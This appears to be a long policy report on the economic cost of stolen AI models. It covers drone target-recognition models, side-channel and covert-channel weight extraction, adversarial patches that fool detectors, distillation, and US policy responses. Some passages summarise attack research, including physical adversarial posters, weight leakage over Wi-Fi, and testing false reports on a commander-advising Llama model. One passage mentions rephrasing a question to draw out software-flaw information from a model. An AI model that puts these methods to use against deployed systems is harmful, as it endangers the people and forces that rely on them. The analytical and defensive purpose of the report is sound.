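The harm from a theft is easier to estimate when the model steers a weapon, because an army knows roughly what its drones cost, how many it launched and how many hit. An autonomous weapon selects and attacks targets without further human action once somebody has activated it. Many drones fit this definition only some of the time. *Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and its Applications* (Simmons-Edler, Lushenko and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of loitering munitions, which are drones that search an area for a target to crash into. The same munition may need a person's approval on one mission and act alone on the next.

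### What the models do

A recognition model receives a picture from the drone's camera many times a second and returns a list of the objects it finds, each with a box around it, a label such as "truck" and a confidence score between 0 and 1. The drone's software ignores scores below a threshold, say 0.6, picks a target from the rest and steers to keep its box in the middle of the picture until impact. Autonomous steering is most useful near the target, where jamming or a hill often cuts the pilot's radio link. CSIS's study of Ukraine's autonomous warfare reports that autonomous navigation raised the share of drones that hit their targets from 10–20% to around 70–80%.

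Other models help a drone navigate when the enemy jams satellite navigation. The drone can compare the ground below with stored aerial pictures, or work out how far it has moved by tracking how the view shifts from frame to frame.

Software can also coordinate a group of drones, for example by dividing up the targets so that two don't attack the same truck. The Chinese state company CETC claims that one person can control a swarm of 96 drones, according to the Foreign Policy Research Institute's *China's Civil-Military Drone Fusion* (2026). Its engineers said on state television that the drones could finish a mission together "even with zero signal". The institute finds this somewhat credible because Chinese civilian companies make similar claims, but a television appearance is weak evidence of how a swarm would perform under jamming.

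### What governments spend on autonomy

In April 2026 the Pentagon asked Congress for $53.6 billion for autonomy, drone platforms and supplying forces under attack in the 2027 budget year, according to DefenseScoop's *DOD moves to make its largest-ever investment in drones and anti-drone weapons* (2026). A year earlier it had asked for $13.4 billion for autonomous systems. The 2027 request also included $21 billion for munitions, counter-drone technology and advanced systems such as the drone jets that will fly alongside crewed fighters. The budget of one office, the Defense Autonomous Warfare Group, would rise about 240-fold, from $225.9 million to as much as $54.6 billion.

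Congress may approve much less. The Senate Appropriations Committee's bill summary, *Defense, 2027*, lists $6.2 billion for drones and counter-drone systems, including an extra $3 billion for the autonomous warfare group. That is about a twelfth of the two requests combined, though the categories don't match exactly. According to the Congressional Research Service, part of the gap arises because the Pentagon requested nearly all the money for Drone Dominance, one of its main drone initiatives, as one-time funding through reconciliation, a separate budget procedure. The committee's *Explanatory Statement for the Department of Defense Appropriations Bill, 2027*, objects to funding lasting programmes this way. It adds that almost a year after Congress passed the previous one-time package, the government had committed only half of the money.

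The Pentagon also plans to put the armed forces' scattered drone projects under one headquarters, the Autonomous Warfare Command. Vincent (2026), in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*, reports that a memo of 30 November set deadlines of 7 January 2027 for nominating its commander and 1 October 2027 for starting operations. Congress must pass a law to create a command of this kind, although, according to the memo, the defence secretary can delegate existing powers if it does not. Myers (2026), in *Funding, force-structure issues could hinder Hegseth's new autonomous command*, reports that the command's start-up money depends on a reconciliation bill that may not pass.

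Ukraine's figures are closer to actual purchases. Its procurement agency signed drone contracts worth 333.6 billion hryvnias in the first half of 2026, twice as much as in the same months of 2025, according to the Ministry of Defence's *Drone contracts totaling more than UAH 333 billion signed for the military* (2026). That is about $8 billion, according to Euromaidan Press' *Ukraine contracted $8 billion in drones this year* (2026). The largest share went on first-person-view drones, which a pilot flies by watching video from the drone's camera.

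The UK government plans to spend more than £5 billion on drones and autonomous systems over four years, according to its *UK drone transformation to strengthen Armed Forces*. Its *Defence Investment Plan* includes £1.6 billion for army drones and ASGARD, a targeting project that uses AI.

The available figures for China and Russia cover all defence spending. China's official budget for 2026 is 1.9096 trillion yuan ($276.8 billion), according to the news site SpaceWar. CSIS's *What Does China Really Spend on its Military?* cites a Pentagon estimate that real spending may be 32 to 63% above the official figure. Procurement documents give a better idea of what the money buys. The Decoder's *Thousands of procurement documents show how China's army wants to weaponize AI* reports that three Georgetown researchers reviewed three years of the Chinese army's requests and found AI projects for unmanned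 combat vehicles, drone swarms and locating targets on land, at sea and in space.

Russia plans to spend 17.1 trillion roubles ($202.6 billion) on defence in 2027, according to Reuters' *Russia raises 2027 military spending by 27%, budget documents show* (2026). The Estonian Foreign Intelligence Service (2026) expects Russia's military reform to produce around 190 unmanned-systems battalions. CSIS's *How Russia Is Building a Sovereign Drone Ecosystem for AI-Driven Autonomy* reports that Russia expects to need a million drone specialists by 2030.

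The American, Ukrainian and British totals cover airframes, motors, batteries and explosives as well as software, and many of the drones have no recognition model. The totals therefore show how much hardware could come to depend on such models, but not what the models cost.

### Why a drone is harder to guard than a data centre

The limits on access and data transfer that protect a frontier model don't work for a model stored on a drone, because the drone carries it across the front line and often crashes there.

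Suppose an army launches 50,000 drones carrying the same model, and each has a 1 in 10,000 chance of coming down in enemy territory with its storage intact and readable. On average the enemy gets five copies, and the chance that it gets at least one is 1 − 0.9999^50,000, or more than 99%. Even if the chance for each drone were ten times lower, the enemy would still have about a 39% chance of getting a copy. The maker of a widely used drone therefore has to plan for the enemy getting the model.

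Armies routinely take captured drones apart, and several have built copies. Iran captured an American RQ-170 surveillance drone in December 2011. In February 2018 Israel shot down an Iranian drone in its airspace, and Israeli officials said Iran had modelled it on the RQ-170. American engineers worked from a captured Iranian Shahed attack drone to design a cheap drone called LUCAS, which costs about $35,000, and US forces deployed it to the Middle East in late 2025. Ukraine's military intelligence identified the computer in Russia's V2U drone as an Nvidia Jetson Orin, a small commercial module for running AI.

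These accounts, like that of the captured Hornet, describe hardware but don't mention anyone recovering a model. An army that extracted an enemy's model would have good reason to keep it secret, so the public record probably understates what armies have recovered.

### What researchers have recovered from small chips

Researchers have shown that attackers can extract information about models from some small AI chips even when they cannot copy the model file from storage. In *BarraCUDA*, Horváth, Chmielewski and colleagues recovered weights from Nvidia Jetson modules by measuring the electromagnetic signals the chips gave off as they ran. In *TPUXtract*, Kurian, Dubey and colleagues (2024) used similar measurements on a Google chip for small devices and identified the settings of a model's layers with 99.91% accuracy, but they did not recover its weights. Both attacks require a working chip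 in a laboratory, and a drone's chip may not survive a crash at 100 kilometres an hour.

*Stealing AI Model Weights Through Covert Communication Channels* (Barbaza, Díaz-Rizo and colleagues, 2025) shows how a thief could steal a model without having the device it runs on. The researchers altered the circuit that prepares a device's Wi-Fi signals so that it leaked the model's weights while the device communicated normally. Someone within Wi-Fi range could collect the leaked pieces and reassemble the model. The researchers recovered four models this way, including a small object detector of the kind a drone might use. Even the largest took less than two hours over a fast, stable connection. Poor reception introduced errors, but the models still worked with a few wrong bits, and repeating the transmission corrected the rest.

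This attack has serious limits as a way to steal a model from an army. The thief must alter the chip before the army buys it and must already know the model's layout. The prototype had no real AI chip, so the researchers supplied the weights from outside. The hidden channel is also slow. It carries one byte in each burst of data, so five million four-byte weights would need 20 million bursts. At 3,000 bursts a second, that takes nearly two hours, and a drone that flew for 20 minutes would leak less than a fifth of the file. A drone that flies without a radio link would leak nothing. The attack is more worrying for an army that buys chips from a country it may one day fight, because the drones could also leak their models while the army trains with them at home for months.

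### If the enemy builds the same weapon

An enemy with a working copy of a model can put it into its own drones, but the copy may be a poor fit. Russia would need a model stolen from Ukraine to find Ukrainian vehicles, but Ukraine would have trained it to find Russian ones. The two armies share many Soviet designs, so the stolen model would still be more useful than one stolen between the United States and China, whose equipment has less in common. The copy is also designed for pictures from a particular camera. Navigation software is not specific to one side's vehicles, so it should be easier to reuse.

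Without the training photographs, the enemy would also struggle to retrain the copy when the season or the front changes. Simmons-Edler and colleagues describe how quickly such models can fail in conditions missing from their training, as when a model trained in forests misidentifies vehicles in a desert. A model captured in Ukraine could well be unreliable on a Pacific island.

The enemy must also build the drones. If it wants 50,000 of them at $5,000 each, it will spend $250 million on hardware. A free copy of a $20 million model cuts the total by about 7%, from $270 million to $250 million.

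The time the enemy gains may be worth far more than the money. Suppose the copy gives the enemy a better recognition model nine months early, the enemy launches 1,000 drones a week, and an average hit does $20,000 of damage. If its drones hit 50% of the time with its old model and 60% with the copy, it gets 3,900 extra hits in 39 weeks, which do $78 million of damage. If it previously had only human-piloted drones that hit 20% of the time, it gets 15,600 extra hits, which do $312 million of damage. The smaller estimate is more realistic for Russia, which already fields drones with their own recognition software.

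### If the enemy learns to fool the model

Someone who has a model's weights can take the calculation that adjusts those weights in training and use it instead to find which changes to a picture would most lower the model's score for "truck". This is called a white-box attack. If the changes still work when printed on a sheet that is hung on a real truck, a drone that uses the model may fly past.

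In a black-box attack, the attacker doesn't have the target model's weights, so they design the pattern on another model and hope the target makes the same mistake. If the target is an online service, they can test the pattern by sending queries to the service, but an army under drone attack sees only hits and misses, and often can't tell whether a drone missed because of a pattern, the wind or a flat battery.

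Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues compared the two kinds of attack indoors and outdoors in *Physical Adversarial Examples for Object Detectors* (2018). They used the weights of one detector, YOLO v2, to design a poster that covered a stop sign. They then filmed the sign from different distances and ran the footage through YOLO v2 and a second detector, Faster R-CNN, whose weights they had not used.

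| Detector | Attack | Frames fooled in the laboratory | Frames fooled outdoors |
|---|---|---|---|
| YOLO v2 | White-box | over 85% | 72.5% |
| Faster R-CNN | Black-box | 85.9% | 40.2% |

Having the weights made almost no difference in the laboratory, but outdoors it raised the success rate by 32 percentage points. Some of that increase may be because one detector is harder to fool than the other. Both detectors were trained on the same public collection of photographs, which probably helped the poster work on the second one. An attacker without the weights might find it harder to fool a military model trained on secret photographs.

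Other tests confirm that attacks lose strength outside the computer. In *Adversarial T-shirt!* (2020), Xu, Zhang and colleagues printed a pattern on a T-shirt that hid the wearer from the YOLO v2 detector in 57% of cases, compared with 74% when they only edited the pictures. In *Physical Adversarial Attacks on an Aerial Imagery Object Detector* (2022), Du, Chen and colleagues put printed patterns on and beside real cars and photographed them from above, as a drone would. The patterns made a detector much worse at finding the cars, but the researchers warn that weather, light and distance complicate such attacks.

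The share of frames in which the detector is fooled also overstates how often a weapon would miss. With a camera that takes 30 pictures a second, the detector in the first row of the table would still find the target about eight times a second, and tracking software can follow the target through the gaps. In *Does Physical Adversarial Example Really Matter to Autonomous Driving?*, Wang, Luo and colleagues (2023) tested well-known stop-sign attacks on a whole simulated self-driving system instead of on the detector alone, and none of the attacks made the car run the sign. Attacks they designed around the car's movement and software worked much better. A captured drone is therefore dangerous because the enemy can test its patterns on the complete weapon, including the camera, the threshold and the steering software as well as the weights.

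But an enemy can often fool a recognition model without stealing anything. In 2023, satellite pictures showed car tyres on the wings of Russian bombers. Schuyler Moore, then chief technology officer of US Central Command, later said that such tyres make it hard for many computer vision models to recognise a plane. In *Four Battlegrounds* (2023), Paul Scharre describes eight US Marines who tried to reach a robot without its recognition system noticing them. Two somersaulted for 300 metres, two hid under a cardboard box and one dressed as a fir tree. All eight succeeded, because the model had learned to recognise people who were walking.

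A theft is therefore responsible only for the additional misses it makes possible. If tyres and netting would have cut a drone's hit rate from 60% to 50% anyway, and the enemy uses the stolen weights to cut it to 40%, the theft accounts for half of the 20-point fall.

### What a fleet of 50,000 drones would lose

A hypothetical army has a recognition model that cost $20 million and puts it in 50,000 drones that cost $5,000 each. The drones cost $250 million in total, and the model adds $400 per drone. The $5,000 price is realistic for Ukraine. The UK government says Ukraine uses roughly 200,000 drones a month, or 1.2 million in half a year, and dividing the agency's $8 billion by that number gives about $6,700 per drone. This is a rough check, because the agency isn't the only buyer and its contracts include some large, expensive drones.

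At a hit rate of 60%, the fleet scores 30,000 hits, at a hardware cost of $8,333 each. The enemy then copies the model, learns to fool it and reduces the hit rate to 40%. The fleet now scores 20,000 hits at $12,500 each. The army has lost 10,000 hits, which it could value in several ways:

| How the army values the 10,000 hits | Loss | Multiple of the model's cost |
|---|---|---|
| The lost third of the fleet's price | $83 million | 4 |
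| The 25,000 extra drones needed to score 30,000 hits again | $125 million | 6 |
| The damage the hits would have done, at $20,000 each | $200 million | 10 |

All three amounts measure the same loss, so the army can't add them up. None of them includes the soldiers who die because a drone missed a gun. If cheap tricks would have caused half of the fall anyway, the first amount is $42 million, still twice what the model cost.

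The model costs little compared with the hardware that relies on it, so even a slight fall in the hit rate can cause a loss greater than the model's cost. Measured by the fleet's price, the loss reaches $20 million once the hit rate drops by 8%, from 60% to about 55%. The loss grows with the size of the fleet, while the model's cost stays the same. With 500,000 drones, the fall to 40% would cost $833 million.

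The army can use most of the work behind the $20 million model to train a replacement. Its losses in the meantime depend on how fast it trains the replacement.

### How retraining and protection limit the loss

Suppose the army launches 1,000 drones a week for 50 weeks. The enemy captures the model on the first day and needs ten weeks to study it, design a pattern and fit it to its vehicles. If the army does nothing, it launches the remaining 40,000 drones at the lower hit rate and loses 8,000 hits, worth $67 million at the fleet's price. If it puts a retrained model into its drones four weeks after the enemy starts using the pattern, it loses only 800 hits, worth $6.7 million. The retraining might cost another $1 million.

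The enemy can capture the new model too. If each version works for ten weeks and then fails for four, the army has 12 bad weeks in 50. In those weeks it would lose 2,400 hits, worth $20 million, and it would pay $3 million for three rounds of retraining. The total, $23 million, is about what the original model cost and much less than the army would lose if it didn't retrain.

An army that used drones as fast as Ukraine does would use up the whole fleet in about a week, before the enemy could react. But it would probably put the same model in the next fleet, and would then lose hits much faster once the enemy's pattern was ready.

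Before it can retrain a model, the army has to notice that something is wrong. Ukraine's Ministry of Defence now uses combat data to rank drones by performance and bases its purchases on the ranking. A drone whose model the enemy had learned to fool should fall in such a ranking. But the army couldn't tell why from the data, because the hit rate also falls when snow covers the ground or the front moves into different terrain. The cause matters because retraining a model on new photographs of snow won't protect it against a printed pattern designed to fool it.

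Another defence is to use more than one model. If half of the drones carry a different model, and the enemy's pattern works half as well on it, those drones hit 50% of the time and the whole fleet 45%. In the outdoor stop-sign test, the black-box attack succeeded 55% as often as the white-box one, so half seems about right. The second model would save 2,500 hits, worth $21 million, so it would barely pay for itself if it cost another $20 million. It should cost less because it can be trained on the same photographs, but the two models would then tend to make the same mistakes.

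Encryption makes the file unreadable without a key, but a drone that works without a radio link has to carry the key. The maker can load the key just before launch and keep it only in memory that goes blank when the power fails. The maker can also add a sensor that erases the model when somebody opens the case. These measures should stop a soldier who picks up wreckage from simply copying the file. They are less reliable if the enemy captures an undamaged drone with its power on, or overruns a depot and takes the equipment that loads the keys. Encrypted storage also doesn't stop a running chip from giving off signals.

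Protection costs more for drones than for a data centre because every drone needs it. At $100 each, the fleet's protection would cost $5 million, a quarter of the price of the model. At $1,000 each, it would cost $50 million, and the army might do better to buy another 10,000 drones. If faulty protection made 1% of the drones erase their model in flight, the army would also lose 300 hits, worth $2.5 million.

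### The captured Sidewinder

In September 1958 Taiwanese pilots fired American heat-seeking Sidewinder missiles at Chinese fighters over the Taiwan Strait. According to the usual account, one missile lodged in a Chinese MiG-17 without exploding, and the pilot flew home with it. China passed the missile to the Soviet Union, whose engineers built a close copy, the K-13, and had it in service about two years later. The American original had taken roughly ten years to go from first sketches to service in 1956. Gennady Sokolovskiy, a Soviet missile designer, later compared the captured Sidewinder to a university course in missile construction. North Vietnamese pilots used the K-13 against American aircraft in the 1960s.

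A captured recognition model is least likely to do the kind of harm the captured Sidewinder did. Soviet engineers could see how each part of the missile worked and apply the lesson to later missiles, and their copy, the K-13, stayed useful for decades. Nobody can read the principles of target recognition out of a list of weights, and a recognition model may be out of date in a few months. But an unencrypted model is easier to reproduce, because it only has to be copied, while the Soviet Union had to learn to manufacture the Sidewinder's parts.

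The Sidewinder's later history also shows how much a military can learn from having its opponent's equipment. Pilots drop flares to try to draw heat-seeking missiles away. In the 1980s the United States had a version of the Sidewinder, the AIM-9P, that was good at ignoring American flares. John Manclark, who commanded a secret US squadron that flew Soviet-built fighters, recalled that when the Americans got hold of Soviet flares, the missile went straight for them. Its designers had tested it on flares that burned differently. The Soviet Union had fooled the missile without seeing inside it, and the United States found the fault only after it obtained the Soviet flares.

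### Models that both sides already have

When an army builds its weapons on a public model, part of what it would want to keep secret is already public. Simmons-Edler and colleagues note that many military systems rely on models and tools from civilian research. Their examples include two systems for advising commanders, Defense Llama from the American company Scale AI and the Chinese army's ChatBIT, both built on Meta's free Llama models.

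The same can happen with recognition models. A drone maker may download a free detector trained on millions of ordinary photographs, then train it further on a few thousand pictures of tanks. This is much cheaper than starting from nothing, but the enemy can download the same detector and use it to design patterns that fool it. These patterns should work better on the drone than ones designed on an unrelated model, because the further training changes only some of what the detector learned. How much better depends on how much the maker has changed the detector, and the enemy can't check without capturing a drone.

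A public base therefore reduces both what the army can lose to theft and what a thief can gain. If the enemy can already use the public detector to cut the hit rate from 60% to 45%, and stealing the finished model lets it reach 40%, the army loses only 2,500 more hits to the theft. At the fleet's price those hits are worth $21 million, compared with $83 million if the enemy had known nothing about the model beforehand. The army would lose the other 7,500 hits, worth $62 million, even without a theft.

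An enemy could manipulate a language model that advises commanders through the reports it reads. Defense Llama's purposes include summarising reports and helping with targeting. An enemy with the same version of Llama could test false reports on it until one produced the wrong advice. The enemy would still have to get that report into the other side's files, and an officer might notice the model's mistake. Buying a closed commercial model would keep the weights from the enemy, but the enemy could often buy access to the same model under a false name, as the companies accused of distilling Claude allegedly did.

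## Weighing the losses against the costs of building and guarding

A frontier developer weighing the cost of theft has to compare sums of very different reliability. This table lists the main ones so far, most of which are for the hypothetical model with a six-month lead.

| Item | Amount | Status |
|---|---|---|
| One year's research and development at OpenAI (2025) | $19.18 billion | Measured, in audited documents |
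| Final training run | $802 million | Estimated; $600 million to $2.8 billion with other speeds and rents |
| Development cost, without salaries | $3.5 to $8.4 billion | Estimated from other companies' spending |
| Replacement cost after two years, final run only | $100 million | Estimated from the past fall in computing needs |
| Answers for a distillation campaign | $2.25 to $6 million | Estimated; Anthropic counted the exchanges but not their length |
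| State operation to steal the weights | up to $10 million, or $1 billion at top priority | Estimated by RAND |
| Owner's loss | $570 million | Estimated from assumed prices and customers |
| National loss, attacks on the power grid only | $67 million to $3.3 billion | Unpriced; the range rests on invented chances of an attack |

The loss from a theft can be smaller or larger than the cost of building the model. The owner in the example loses less than it spent on its final run, and if a foreign ministry keeps the copy to itself, the owner loses only about $1.8 million a year. But the ten-person company lost at least five times what its crack detector had cost, and the army with 50,000 drones lost about four times the price of its model. The loss depends on what the owner would have earned and what the thief does next, rather than on the money already spent.

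A developer's loss from a theft is loosely connected to the cost of building the model, because a developer normally builds a model only if it expects to earn more than the model costs. If its forecast was right, a theft that destroyed all those earnings on the first day would cost the developer more than building the model did. Most thefts would destroy only part of the earnings. Harm to other people is not connected to the building cost in this way.

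### How much a company should spend on security

Expected loss is the chance of a theft multiplied by the damage it would do. Suppose the developer has a 20% chance each year of losing its model to a thief who sells access to it. At $570 million per theft, the expected loss is $114 million a year. Spending more than that each year on prevention would exceed what it could be expected to save, and the best amount is usually much lower because the first security measures tend to reduce the risk most.

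Lawrence Gordon and Martin Loeb, two accounting professors at the University of Maryland, worked out how much lower in *The Economics of Information Security Investment* (2002). In their model, a company chooses the spending that gives it the largest net benefit:

net benefit = (chance of theft without the spending − chance with it) × loss − spending

The company should stop spending more on security when another dollar would reduce the expected loss by less than a dollar. Gordon and Loeb calculated the best amount to spend for two families of curves that describe how spending reduces the chance of a breach. In both, that amount never exceeded 1/e, or about 37%, of the expected loss.

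For the developer, that ceiling is $42 million a year. If every $20 million of yearly spending halves the chance of theft, which fits one of the two families, the sums in millions of dollars are:

| Spending | Chance of theft | Expected loss | Spending plus expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20% | 114 | 114 |
| 20 | 10% | 57 | 77 |
| 40 | 5% | 28.5 | 68.5 |
| 60 | 2.5% | 14 | 74 |
| 80 | 1.25% | 7 | 87 |

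The developer does best by spending about $40 million on guarding the model, or 35% of its expected loss. Spending another $20 million would save it only $14 million. For comparison, $40 million is about 0.2% of what OpenAI spent on research and development in 2025.

To get this result, Gordon and Loeb assume that the company cares only about the average outcome, so it treats a 1% chance of losing $10 billion like a certain loss of $100 million. They also assume that it makes its decision once, against attackers who don't adapt. They leave out catastrophic losses, which worry governments most.

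Their model also assumes that each extra dollar adds less protection than the one before, which may be false for a network that is safe only when every gap is closed. Suppose $80 million would stop all theft and anything less would achieve nothing. The developer should then spend the $80 million, even if that is 70% of its expected loss. The 37% rule is a useful check on a security budget, but Jan Willemson showed in 2006 that other plausible relationships between spending and protection can also break it.

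The cost of halving the chance of theft is the hardest number to find. If it were $100 million instead of $20 million, the developer should not spend more than it already does, because the first $100 million would save it only $57 million.

### Adding the national loss

The developer's calculation leaves out everybody else. In the power-grid example, a theft added between $67 million and $3.3 billion of expected damage, with $667 million as the middle case. If the thief both sold access to the copy and used it for hacking, the whole country's loss would be the owner's $570 million plus the damage to others. The best yearly spending then changes as follows:

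| Damage to others per theft | Best spending if $20 million halves the chance | Best spending if $100 million does |
|---|---|---|
| None | $40 million | nothing |
| $67 million | $43 million | nothing |
| $667 million | $62 million | $78 million |
| $3.3 billion | $95 million | $244 million |

When security is cheap, a company acting in its own interest spends $40 million, while $62 million would be best for the country. When security is expensive, as protection against a leading state is likely to be, the company may spend nothing extra, even though the country would gain if it spent $78 million or more.

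The gap between what the owner would spend on security and what the country would want is also wide when the thief is a state that sells nothing. A ministry that uses the copy only for hacking might cost the owner $1.8 million in profit and perhaps $20 million for an investigation. At a 20% chance of theft, the owner's expected loss is about $4 million a year, so even the cheaper kind of security isn't worth buying. Counting the $667 million of damage to others, the country would want about $45 million spent on security. The owner would get some of this protection anyway, because defences against spies also stop competitors and because it worries about its reputation.

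One company's security also does little good if the thief can steal an equally good model elsewhere. Suppose three developers have equally good models, and each has an independent 20% chance of losing its model to a rival state. The chance that the state gets at least one is 49%. If one developer cuts its own risk to 5%, that chance falls only to 39%. If all three do so, it falls to 14%. The benefit of acting alone would be even smaller if a state that failed to steal from one developer tried harder at the next.

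These are the main economic reasons for public rules or subsidies. A rule that made the first developer spend $62 million instead of $40 million would leave it about $7 million a year worse off and spare the rest of the country about $18 million in expected damage. A $7 million subsidy could achieve the same result without a loss to the company. But a regulator would have to estimate the chances and damages behind these figures, and a company hoping for a subsidy has a reason to exaggerate them.

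The experts surveyed by Gekker and colleagues ranked partnerships for joint public and private investment in AI security sixth in importance. The stated purpose of these partnerships is to pay for protection that no organisation could achieve alone. The experts ranked a free collection of security tools and guidance first for cost-effectiveness.

Distillation produces a similar gap between companies. Amazon, Google and Microsoft sell access to American developers' models through their cloud services, alongside models from DeepSeek, MiniMax and Moonshot. CNAS points out that these services don't depend on any particular model staying ahead. Amazon promises customers that it won't share their questions or answers with the model's developer, so a developer may not see a distillation campaign that runs through Amazon's cloud. The promise protects honest customers' privacy, which is a good reason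 to keep it.

### What the highest security would cost

Nobody seems to have published the full cost of SL4 or SL5 security, the levels meant to stop state agencies and leading states. OpenAI and Anthropic are reportedly at or just below SL3, so neither can give a figure from experience.

There is slightly more evidence about the delay. RAND thought in 2024 that SL5 was still out of reach. Two years later, Gekker and colleagues' ten most important priorities included confidential computing, which protects data while a chip is working on it, and building a tamper-resistant hardware module for weights. If developers still need to design or adapt such hardware, they can't reach the highest levels just by spending more.

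A one-gigawatt data centre costs about $38 billion up front. If stronger security added 5%, a figure invented for this rough calculation, it would cost $1.9 billion, or $380 million a year over five years. If it cut the yearly chance of theft from 20% to 1%, it would pay for itself only if each theft did at least $2 billion of damage. The $3.9 billion in the worst of the three cases exceeds that threshold, but the owner's $570 million loss and the $1.24 billion total with moderate damage to the power grid do not. The true threshold could be much lower, because the same equipment would protect several models and the company's know-how.

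Delaying a release may matter more to a developer than the price of security equipment. The hypothetical model earns $500 million a month until rivals catch up. If security work postponed its release by a month and rivals kept to their schedule, the developer would lose one of its six months without competition, worth up to $500 million. It should therefore accept a delay of no more than about a week to remove an expected loss of $114 million. The country might accept about seven weeks in the worst case for the power grid, but a later release would also shorten the country's lead.

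Slower research is expensive too. If extra checks and restricted access wasted 1% of a year's $8.4 billion in research compute, the loss would be $84 million, twice the best security budget in the first table. Staff who can't copy files freely or discuss their methods with colleagues may waste much more. This supports the RAND experts who thought strict limits on access would be unworkable, but it isn't an argument against cheap measures such as removing old accounts.

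Secrecy also has drawbacks for people outside the company. Researchers elsewhere learn less when a developer stops publishing its methods, and outsiders find it harder to test a model on an isolated network. Open-weight developers can't use these protections once they publish their models. A rule that required SL5 for every capable model would in effect forbid open-weight releases of those models. It would make more sense to reserve the highest security for unreleased models that are well ahead of the free ones.

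### The White House memorandum on distillation

In NSTM-4, a memorandum issued by the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy on 23 April 2026, Michael Kratsios told the heads of federal agencies that groups based mostly in China were using proxy accounts to copy American models. Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* reports that he promised to share intelligence about their tactics with American companies and help them build defences. The joint advisory in September, which named six Chinese companies, made some of this information public.

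The memorandum could reduce the sales owners lose to imitators and the months a rival country gains, but it does little about stolen weights. It could help most where each company sees only part of a distillation campaign. An imitator can send some of its questions to OpenAI directly and the rest through Microsoft or Amazon, so that none of the three notices anything unusual. CNAS reports that companies are slow to share information because they are unsure what competition law and the Stored Communications Act, a privacy law, allow. It wants the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission to confirm that companies may share technical signs of distillation.

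Just Security objects that measures such as intelligence sharing are purely defensive, because a company caught distilling keeps what it has learned. Kratsios was more optimistic about defence, arguing that foreign developers should have little confidence in models built on distillation because the methods of detecting it are improving. If he is right, the loss from distillation should shrink even without sanctions.

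Some recent evidence supports him. *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (Zhou, 2026) describes defences that Anthropic introduced in October, including one that stops users from editing earlier parts of a conversation to extract Claude's reasoning. A month later, The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026) reported that Z.ai had missed its November target for GLM-5.5, a model with roughly three trillion weights. An unnamed person familiar with the matter attributed the delay partly to better safeguards against distillation. If such safeguards kept an imitator like the one in the example off the market for two months, they would save the owner $190 million.

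That is one source's account of one model, and Z.ai has since released a newer one. GLM-5.4, released on 23 November, is built on an existing model with 750 billion weights. Z.ai says it can match models three or four times as large.

### The bill against model extraction

The *Deterring American AI Model Theft Act of 2026* (H.R. 8283; U.S. House of Representatives, 2026) would add penalties for foreign companies that extract American models' capabilities or supply the fraudulent accounts used to do so. The State Department would have 180 days to identify these companies, and would publish the extractors' names on an "AI Model Extraction Attackers List". A committee would then decide whether to put the companies on the Entity List, a trade blacklist that requires suppliers to have a licence to sell them American goods. The president could also freeze the companies' American assets.

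Despite its title, the bill is mainly about distillation. It defines an attack in terms of querying a model, so it might not cover a spy who copies the weights file. Like the memorandum, it could reduce losses from imitation. FDD Action (2026), an advocacy group that supports the bill, also expects it to close a way around chip controls.

The Congressional Budget Office's *H.R. 8283, Deterring American AI Model Theft Act of 2026* (2026) puts the bill's direct cost at $35 million up to 2031, including the work of five full-time employees. That is about $7 million a year, which the owner in the example loses to a copy in just over two days. The office also expects the penalties to affect very few additional people and companies, which keeps the cost low but means that most of the benefit would have to come from deterrence.

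Critics are more worried about whom the government would punish. 何 (2026), in *美國防堵AI模型竊取法案引疑慮 恐阻礙創新*, reports the objection that the bill relies too heavily on terms of service, which are private contracts that a company can change at any time. The bill's text supports this concern, because breaching terms that forbid training on a model's answers counts as an attack even if nobody used a false name. Any foreign company that carries out such an attack becomes an "entity of concern", whether it is based in Paris or Beijing. 何 also reports fears that the public list would rest on developers' unverified accusations, and that the bill could hinder open-source and safety research. One suggested remedy is to require both deliberate account fraud and systematic extraction.

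The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the bill in April, but in mid-November Hansen (2026), in *The Case for Distillation Regulation in the AI Race*, was still urging Congress to pass it. The bill will lapse when the current Congress ends in January 2027 unless both houses pass it first. Even if they did, the government would have 210 days to make its first Entity List decisions, which is longer than a six-month lead would last.

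Members of both parties proposed a milder bill in October. It would have the government develop guidance on distillation and bring companies together to discuss cyber defence (Johnson, 2026, *Bipartisan bill would develop federal guidance for distillation attacks*). One sponsor argued that staying ahead is "incredibly expensive" for American companies and that distillation rewards stealing over innovation.

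### Export controls on models

A Commerce Department letter of 12 June 2026 required a licence to give any foreign person access to Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5, even inside the United States. Anthropic had no quick way to check every user's nationality, so both models went offline. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reports that on 26 June the department let a list of approved organisations use Mythos again. Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* reports that the department withdrew the controls altogether a few days later. Anthropic had restored worldwide access to Fable by 1 July, according to Bove's *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (2026).

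Controls like these could reduce the national loss from foreign hackers who use an American model and make distillation harder. They would hardly affect a thief who copies the weights, because the theft bypasses licensing. They also come too late once a file is public. *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (Khawam, 2026) makes this point about models that developers publish, and it applies equally to leaked ones.

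In the example, 19 days offline would have cost the owner about $300 million in profit, more than half of what it loses when its model is copied. Anthropic probably lost a smaller share of its profit, since it still had older models to sell.

The reason for the controls was also disputed. Roytburg (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO pitch has a new problem*, cites media reports that Amazon researchers got Fable to reveal information about software flaws by rephrasing a question. Anthropic called the flaws minor and said rival models could find them too. Dozens of security executives signed a letter calling this normal for any model that writes secure code. One of them, Chris Wysopal of the security firm Veracode, argued that removing the models hurt defenders as well as attackers. David Linthicum, a cloud analyst, expected a "chilling effect" on research, because other developers might hesitate to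 release a model the government could block.

S&P Global (2026) reports that Jeffrey Kessler, the official in charge of export controls, told Congress that no other agencies had reviewed the decision and that the law didn't require them to. The decision's legal basis is uncertain. Ten days before the letter, CNAS had written that Kessler's bureau did not count answering questions through an API as a controlled export.

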